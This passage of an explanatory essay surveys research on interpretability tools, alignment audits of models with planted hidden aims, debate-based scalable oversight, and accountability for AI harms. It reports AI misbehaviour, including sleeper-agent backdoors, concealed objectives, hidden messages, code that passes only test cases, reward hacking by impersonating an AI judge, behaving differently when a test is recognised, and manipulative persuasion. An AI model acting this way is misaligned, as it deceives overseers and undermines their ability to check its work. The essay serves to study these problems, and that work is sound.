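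In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The team fitted a probe using little more than the difference in the model's internal activity between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the model's bad responses from its good ones almost perfectly. The team warned that the way researchers had planted the trigger might have made it unusually easy to detect.

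A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to collect examples of. It also can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, a probe might detect an applicant's birthplace in a lending model's activity even if birthplace had no effect on the score.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can collect labelled examples of an aim they haven't thought of. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activity into recurring parts without labels. Reading the numbers in *h* one at a time doesn't work well, because a network seems to represent more concepts than there are numbers in *h*, and the concepts overlap.

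A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on a large collection of recorded activity. It turns *h* into a much longer list, *z*, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

z = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + c

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss as small as possible:

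‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activity ĥ differs from the original. The second adds up the entries of *z*, so it penalises the autoencoder for using many of them at once. The researchers choose λ to set the strength of this penalty. For any one token, most of the entries are zero.

A feature is one entry of *z* together with the column of *D* that it multiplies. The column is a direction in the space of possible activity, and the entry measures how much of that direction is present. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activity (3, 4) exactly from 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 of the third alone. Using the third feature gives a smaller penalty, because the entries add up to 5 instead of 7. Researchers usually keep every direction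 the same length, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the entries tiny and the directions very long.

Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by having a language model label it based on the texts that activate it most strongly. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for inspecting Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the labels for that model included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels are guesses. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" might respond to any text about manipulation, including the plot of a novel, so its activity doesn't prove that the model is manipulating anyone.

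### Changing the activity to test for a cause

Probes and autoencoders show which internal activity accompanies a behaviour. To find out whether that activity causes the behaviour, researchers change the activity and run the model again.

One method is activation patching. A researcher could run a lending model on two applicants who differ only in birthplace, then copy the activity of one layer from the accepted applicant's run into the refused applicant's. If the refusal turns into an acceptance, the effect of birthplace passes through that layer. The researcher can repeat this with smaller pieces of activity to locate the effect more precisely.

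Another method is steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activity as it runs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an "honesty" direction by recording activity for honest and dishonest responses and subtracting one from the other. They added it at every token in layer 40 of a model, hoping the model would reveal what it had learned to hide.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) sets a sensible standard for such experiments. The intervention should produce the change the explanation predicts and leave unrelated behaviour alone. If researchers think they have found the part of a model that compares two items when it sorts a list, they should be able to make the model swap those two items and no others. The honesty direction did not meet this standard. When it was applied, models often confessed to misalignment they did not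 have, so a confession obtained this way is poor evidence of a hidden aim.

### Audits of models with planted aims

An alignment audit is a structured search of a model for aims or tendencies that its developer did not intend. Nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden aims, so researchers test auditing methods by planting an aim in a model and asking other researchers to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about such flaws, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. They also trained it to conceal the aim. The model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It also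 exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as particular habits.

Four teams who knew nothing about the aim then investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. This is some evidence that looking inside a model helps, but it is hard to say how strong, because the successful teams also had the training data, and searching it was one of the methods that worked. Four teams are also a very small sample.

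AuditBench uses an AI investigator instead of human teams, so researchers can repeat the same search many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours ranged from flattering every user to subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents that described it. They also used two methods, one tougher than the other, to train the models not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models.

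The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows results for some of the tools, over 16 runs per model.

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
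| Prefilling, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering a user. In the second method, the model writes a message that a user might send. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Without the helper, another language model that writes many varied prompts, none of these tools did better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had text completion but no helper, it never tried the tool.

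Tools that look inside helped with some models. One had a planted scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features included ones about regulation and criticism of government. But prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

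The success of text completion probably depends a lot on how the researchers planted the behaviours. The method worked best on models that had learned them from documents, reaching 86.6 per cent in one group. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own hidden behaviour may well reproduce them when it continues plain text, but if an aim arose by accident during training, there would be no such documents to reproduce. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. AuditBench gives developers a good reason to try simple prompting methods first, but it doesn't show that those methods would find an aim nobody planted.

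These rates also limit what a developer can conclude from a clean audit. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden tendency, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect the tendency 58 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9.5 per cent. If it would detect the tendency only 22.2 per cent of the time, the chance falls to just over 16 per cent.

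### Whether asking the model is enough

Prompting might do well in an audit only because the model states the real reasons for its behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying whether models were trained to explain their answers truthfully. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about some of ten facts. For example, one rule might lead a model to violate a safety policy when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true reasons for their answers, a third learned to give confident reasons based on facts that the rule ignored, and a third were not trained to give reasons.

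An AI auditor saw ten random cases, the model's answers to them, and sometimes the output of one tool. It had to work out the rule and predict the model's answers in 90 other cases. Guessing would get about half right.

| Information in addition to the ten cases | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
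| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked better than any tool that looked inside it, as long as the model told the truth. Relevance patching worked best when the model gave false reasons or had not been trained to give reasons. It refines a method that uses gradients, which measure how much the answer would change if part of the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how features affect one another on the way to an answer, did not reliably add anything.

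Zhong and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. They used each tool's output to score each fact, then examined what made the scores vary. For relevance patching, whether the fact was part of the hidden rule explained more than half of the variation. For the other tools they analysed, apart from plain gradients, it explained less than 3 per cent. Those tools mostly detected information in the model's input, whether or not it affected the answer. In the lending example, they might have detected an applicant's birthplace in the network without showing whether it counted against her.

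An auditor of a real model doesn't know which column of the table applies, because the audit is partly meant to find out whether the model explains itself truthfully. But she can compare the stated rule with decisions she has already seen. If a rule about irrelevant facts matched each decision half the time by luck, it would match ten in a row only about once in 1,000 times. This may be why false reasons did fairly little damage in Pando. The check would be less useful for an aim that seldom affects decisions, because the false rule would then fit nearly all of them.

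Developers could also try to make models more truthful about themselves. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then honestly said whether its answer was true. They then gave it tasks with a goal it was told to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more. The model always denied having a secret goal before this training but almost always admitted it afterwards, with false confessions in at most 1 per cent of cases. This is impressive for such simple training, but the model could read the secret goal in its instructions. A model may be unable to report an aim that exists only in its weights.

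### Prediction as a test of an explanation

Researchers who plant a rule know the right answer, but nobody has an answer key for a model's ordinary behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Their system, CHIVE, produces the cases for this test in four steps:

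1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second AI model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Another AI model judges how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function that produced random whole numbers. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returned numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. This fits the explanation that the original names misled the model. If the model had just been bad at the arithmetic, renaming the inputs should have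 made little difference.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's activity. One was a sparse autoencoder. The other two, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, are language models trained to describe activity in words. A separate AI agent, the predictor, read a conversation and a claim that an edit would change the model's behaviour, then estimated the chance that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. Renaming the inputs changed the frequency by 83 points, so a claim that this edit would change the behaviour counted as true.

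None of the three tools made the predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. This held for two models under test and three families of predictor. Another AI model worked overnight to improve how the tools were used, but this didn't help. The tools did improve some predictions. For the random-number function, one of them indicated that the model was probably thinking of a number "between min and max", which pointed to the names. In other cases the tools missed the cause or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions stated a causal link between them for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims.

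This is a fair test of reading a model's activity, but not of interpretability as a whole. The rules barred the predictor from changing the activity, because an agent that could do so might just have rerun the experiment. The behaviours were also fairly simple, and an aim such as deceiving a grader may leave clearer traces than a coding mistake. Still, if tools can't improve predictions about simple mistakes, there is little reason yet to trust them on behaviour that is harder to check.

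CHIVE's experiments were more useful as training material. Models trained on them became considerably better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, even in a type of test not included in the training. Language models' poor knowledge of their own decision boundaries may therefore be partly due to a lack of training. However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens, without relying on the model's prediction.

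### How the newest system cards use these tools

Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its system cards, often to support statements about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, quote one card's finding that "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". Such statements often imply a prediction about what the model would have done without that belief. For example, a finding that the model considered a forbidden action legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained from it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They note that most case studies in system cards do not compare the tools with simply reading the transcript, so it is generally unclear how much the tools added.

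The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, reports a larger-scale use of the tools. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews every transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores each one from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects this treatment to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

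The same post by cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This gap is serious because if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. The scores also depend on inferring causes from internal activity, which the tools in CHIVE did badly.

An intervention would be more informative. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic's researchers suppressed the earlier Mythos Preview's internal signs of having recognised a test, then checked whether its behaviour changed. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar check that searches the model's written reasoning, rather than its internals, for thoughts about how it will be graded. This is easier for outsiders to follow, but it misses anything the model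 doesn't write down.

### Who can act on a finding

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability research should be judged by the decisions it makes possible. They list five audiences and what each could do with the results:

- Developers and researchers can change the training data or remove a behaviour.
- Engineers at a deployer can fix failures in a particular application.
- Specialists such as doctors can check whether the model's reasoning makes sense.
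- End users can decide whether to trust an output.
- Policymakers and auditors can enforce rules.

A loan applicant whom a bank rejects after running her details through a model doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. She isn't using the model, so she has no output to override. She couldn't do the research herself either, because most methods need considerable expertise and the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. The finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" would be useless to her, and Orgad and colleagues observe that even a developer may need something more specific.

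A rejected applicant could still benefit if somebody worked out what the finding meant for her case. Suppose an audit of Ted's résumé screener found that it marked people down for attending certain colleges. Ted could retrain it, and the companies using it could identify those applicants and offer them a new assessment. The applicant would need to know that the tool had counted her college against her, that this was a mistake, and how to have her application reconsidered. She depends on the developer to look for the problem, and on the developer and deployer to tell her what they find, unless an examiner can make them do so.

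A company's claim to have looked inside its model and found nothing wrong deserves caution. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is still a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public.

### Why a right to reasons cannot replace this work

Even if everyone affected by an AI system had an enforceable right to the true reasons for its decisions, developers would still need to search for hidden aims, because some of those aims would never lead anyone to ask for reasons. AuditBench's planted behaviours include several of this kind. Users are unlikely to complain when a model flatters them or quietly encourages them to become emotionally attached. Another AuditBench model hid messages about AI welfare in its output only when it appeared to be producing training data for other models. That behaviour might later affect many people,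 but none of them would have received a decision to contest.

Other tendencies are invisible in any single case. Imagine that 1,000 customers ask an assistant to choose between two equally good suppliers, one cheaper and the other faster. An assistant with no preference would recommend each about 500 times. Suppose a hidden preference for the faster supplier raises its total to 550. About 50 customers then get a different recommendation than they otherwise would have, but none of them can tell. If one of them asks why, the assistant says that the supplier is faster, which is true. An auditor who counted all 1,000 recommendations would probably notice the preference, because chance alone would seldom push the total above 530 or so. In a sample of 100, a preference of the same size would be indistinguishable from chance.

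As with the scan reader, the hard part is knowing what to count. Internal tools could provide clues, as when the sparse autoencoder pointed AuditBench's investigator towards regulation.

Even a right to a fully faithful explanation can't expose a hidden preference until the developer has found it. Such a right may still encourage companies to investigate. Complexity was no excuse in CK's case, so a deployer that can't explain its system has a reason to press the developer for an audit. But that pressure mainly concerns past decisions, and there can be entirely innocent reasons for everything a model has done so far, even if it would misbehave in some future situation.

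Complaints can nevertheless help auditors decide where to look. One of AuditBench's models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A programmer who complained that her code passed every test but failed on other inputs would have told the investigator what to check.

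## Supervising work that the supervisor cannot check unaided

A developer who could trace everything inside a model might still not know whether the model's work was good. If an AI agent completes a research project that involved hundreds of decisions, someone still has to judge the project itself. This matters most during training, when the supervisor's mistakes shape what the model learns.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems using RLAIF, which is training on scores from an AI judge. The judge was a weaker model, and there was no answer key. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had begun adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of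 the time.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a supervisor judge AI work that is too hard or too long to check unaided. Most of these methods use one AI system to help check another. The supervisor can be a person or a weaker model standing in for a person.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. In a common version, one model is the solver and the other is the critic.

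1. The solver answers a question and defends the answer.
2. The critic attacks whatever it considers the weakest point.
3. They take turns replying, up to a limit.
4. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that both models learn to win by being right. In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

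An example shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose a model works out a company's closing balance in 1,024 steps, each adding one entry to the running balance. The judge knows the opening balance but doesn't have time to go through the entries. At step 700 the model entered €9,000 for a €900 invoice, so its closing balance is €8,100 too high.

1. The solver states the balance after step 512. This is correct, so the critic points to the second half, steps 513 to 1,024.
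2. The solver states the balance after step 768. This is too high, so the critic points to steps 513 to 768.
3. The solver states the balance after step 640. This is correct, so the critic points to steps 641 to 768.

Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so after ten rounds only step 700 of the original 1,024 is left. The judge then compares one invoice with one change in the balance. A million steps would take 20 rounds.

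The solver can't hide a mistake by lying about a midpoint. Every disputed stretch starts at a correct balance and ends at a wrong one, so one of its halves must contain a mistake, whatever number the solver gives for the middle. If the solver has made no mistakes, a critic that objects anyway will end up at a correct step and lose.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which the solver writes out every step and the critic names a faulty one. If each step is a yes-or-no operation on two inputs, the judge has to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, where *s* is the number of steps. For 1,024 steps that is 13 bits, of which ten identify the step the critic named, one gives the solver's result at that step and two give its inputs.

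### Where the assumptions break

The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, and the accounts are easy because the critic can work out the correct balance at any point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when the critic can't do this. A dishonest solver can split an easy question into claims so hard that neither model can find the false one, even if both know that the conclusion is wrong. A critic that had to guess the faulty half in each of ten rounds would reach a single faulty step about once in 1,024 debates. The problem arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning it.

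In their solution, the critic instead gives each of the solver's claims a probability of being true, and the solver has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong. If neither model can find the flaw, the solver can't do this and loses. But a correct argument can also lose if its conclusion depends on very small changes in these probabilities. An earlier version of the paper had a hard-to-spot flaw of its own, an error in the main theorem that three of its authors later found and fixed.

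Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain why it may be reasonable to reject such fragile arguments. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the solver says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the solver has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic that checks ten of the 66 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding a misreported paper. But if the solver says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the result, and ten random checks would find it only 20 per cent of the time. Under their rules, the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive, and the solver loses.

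Debate also assumes that the judge can decide the last step correctly. If she would get 1 per cent of the 1,024 steps wrong, there are about ten where she might see a mistake that isn't there. The critic chooses where the debate goes, so a dishonest one can steer it towards one of those steps.

### Critiques and checkable solutions

A method that needs fewer resources uses a single critique. One model answers, another criticises the answer, and the judge reads both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

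Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. For comparison, they had the solver defend its answer with no critic present. In three pairings, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally. In the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later replies had no measurable effect.

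Another approach is to train the solver to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues developed a version of this called a prover-verifier game.

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether solutions are correct, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The larger model also learns, in a separate role, to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
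4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the cycle repeats.

The method should make correct solutions easier to follow and the verifier harder to fool. But Elasky and colleagues point out that it aims at legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. It also needs problems with known answers, and the developer doesn't have those answers for the work that most needs checking.

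### How well judges do

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved people's accuracy, but judges in its own longer debates were more accurate than those with a single adviser. The debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, and the gains were smaller. Some of debate's early success therefore probably came from giving judges information they lacked rather than helping them reason. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further by training the debaters.

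*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger tests with laypeople. The 507 participants judged claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Some read a debate between two copies of the model, while others questioned a single copy that argued for one answer. The researchers also tested weaker AI models as judges.

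| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The result for people is encouraging, but they were still wrong more than four times in ten. The people who read debates also started out worse than guessing, so some of their improvement may be a return towards 50 per cent. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing to the gain from reading it. Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that. A developer can't assume that a method that helps people will also help an AI judge that replaces them.

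Debate helped the AI judge more in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, where adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

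In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. An instruction is much easier to override than an aim the model has learned, so this result doesn't remove the need for alignment audits.

It is less clear how well these methods will work as the gap in skill between models and their supervisors grows. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this in four games, including debate and a contest over hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in skill, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. In experiments with small models, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that better judges were fooled less deeply, but it had too few pairings to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect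 of the gap.

Unlike mathematics and code, much of the work that developers want to supervise has no correct answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs on which they had strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched these preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

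A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might raise both figures. Even so, a developer who used such a model to choose between research proposals would be training on a very noisy signal, and a debate about the proposals might never reach a step as easy to check as an invoice.

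### Persuading a judge without informing her

A debate can persuade a judge without teaching her anything true, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to worry about this. In experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change opinions on UK policies or raise money for charity. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

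The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If training rewards a model for convincing people who can hardly tell true claims from false ones, the model could learn to make more claims instead of better ones.

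Supporters of debate can reply that nobody was arguing the other side in those conversations, and that an equally capable opponent could have pointed out the false claims. That is fair, but an opponent doesn't remove the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or fallacies. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater's tricks might work less well, but training a model to win debates would also select for manipulations that work.

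The order of speaking mattered even more. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The average was about 52 per cent, barely better than chance, but the researchers had chosen the innocent suspects because readers tended to think them guilty.

Limiting how much the models can write may help. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Kenton and colleagues found that without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. A 150-word limit stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Giving the solver an additional reply can also help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solver's work, and letting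 the solver respond restored most of the lost accuracy.

Judges might also do better if they knew what to look at. In the detective debates, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Better judges may just pay more attention to evidence, though, so telling everyone to do so might not help. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists like those proposed for courtroom judges. Style can't change the amount on an invoice, so the objection is much weaker when a debate ends with something the judge can look up, as in the accounts, than when the last question is still a matter of opinion.

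### Whether affected people could use the same methods

Someone who asks a chatbot about her symptoms, or receives an automated refusal, is also a weaker judge of a stronger system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge with a single adviser. When the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, such judges do worse than judges of a debate. A second model that argued the other side might therefore help the person decide.

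A loan applicant may be a better judge than the developer's in one respect, because she knows what she owes even if she doesn't understand the scoring model. If a lender refuses her, a critic working for her could go through the lender's file, find a wrongly recorded debt and ask her about it.

But a developer pays for both models and trains them against each other, whereas an applicant would have to pay for her own critic or rely on one from the lender, which would gain nothing if the critic won. A general-purpose chatbot may not be good enough either. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that using a critic they had not trained alongside the solver was no better than using none. That result concerns training, so a chatbot might still find a plain error in a file, but only if the lender gave it access to the file.

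The applicant also has less room for error. A judge who is right 58 per cent of the time can still give a useful training signal over thousands of examples if the mistakes are random. But the applicant has only one case, and such a judge would have a 42 per cent chance of getting it wrong. Liu and colleagues doubt that showing users competing arguments would necessarily protect them from persuasion, especially if a system could tailor its style to each person.

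The choice of question can decide the outcome before either model argues, and in training the developer makes that choice. If the department behind Robodebt had asked two models whether its computer had divided people's income correctly, the honest answer would have been yes, but it would often have been no if a claimant had asked whether she owed the money.

The developer and the applicant also need different standards for a good answer. A developer wants to know whether the output is what it intended, so a judge who applies the lender's policy correctly has judged well. The applicant may think the policy itself is unfair, for example because it penalises people who move house often. A debate can address that complaint only if the judge may apply a standard other than the lender's, such as equality law. The judge would also need the power to change the decision, as a reviewer on appeal might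 have, because an applicant who is the only judge could agree with the critic and still not get the loan.

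## Holding someone to account

An applicant who wins her appeal gets the loan, but she may also want someone to answer for the mistake. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

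The definition has four parts, and each can fail because somebody lacks the knowledge it requires.

| Part | Knowledge it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The affected person knows which organisations built and used the system | A jobseeker rejected by Ted's résumé screener sees only the employer's name |
| To whom | The examiner sees the evidence that the organisation has | An official misled the Ombudsman who examined Robodebt |
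| About what | Somebody can find the cause | Ted does not know that his screener is biased |
| With what consequence | A court can connect the harm to someone's conduct or product | A patient cannot show why a program missed her tumour |

To complain about an AI system, a person needs to know only that it affected her, that the result looks wrong and where to send the complaint. The examiner who investigates the complaint and the developer need to know more, because the examiner has to find the cause and the developer has to answer the examiner's questions. When a system is opaque to the people it affects, the process therefore tends to stop at the start because nobody complains. Opacity to developers stops it later, when an examiner has asked the right question and nobody can answer it.

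### Whether anyone is to blame for what nobody foresaw

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.
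3. They therefore lack the control that responsibility requires.
4. When the machine's behaviour causes harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

One weakness of the argument is that people can be responsible for an output they could not have predicted. The developers of the imaginary scan reader could not have predicted which tumours it would miss, but they knew that it would miss some and could have measured how many. A hospital that let an untrained volunteer read scans could not excuse itself by saying that nobody knew which ones the volunteer would get wrong. People who deploy a system they don't understand have chosen to do so, and others can ask them what they tested, whom they warned and why they thought the remaining risk was acceptable.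 Deborah Johnson gave a related reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on human choices and not on how complicated the technology is.

This reply closes only part of the gap. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly, pays for an alignment audit that finds nothing, and releases the model, which then harms someone through a tendency nobody had reason to suspect. Blaming the developer seems unfair, like blaming a doctor for a side effect that no trial could have revealed. But this excuse no longer applies once that kind of failure is known. Researchers have already reported that models cheat on tasks and behave differently when they recognise a test, so a developer can't call such failures unforeseeable, even if it can't predict when they will happen.

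It can also be hard to establish which of the many organisations behind a system is to blame. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) lists developers, data collectors, annotators, companies that build one AI system into another, and users, among others. Each can blame another's part of the work. This can happen even when the software doesn't use machine learning, as was the case in Robodebt.

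### Secrecy as a choice

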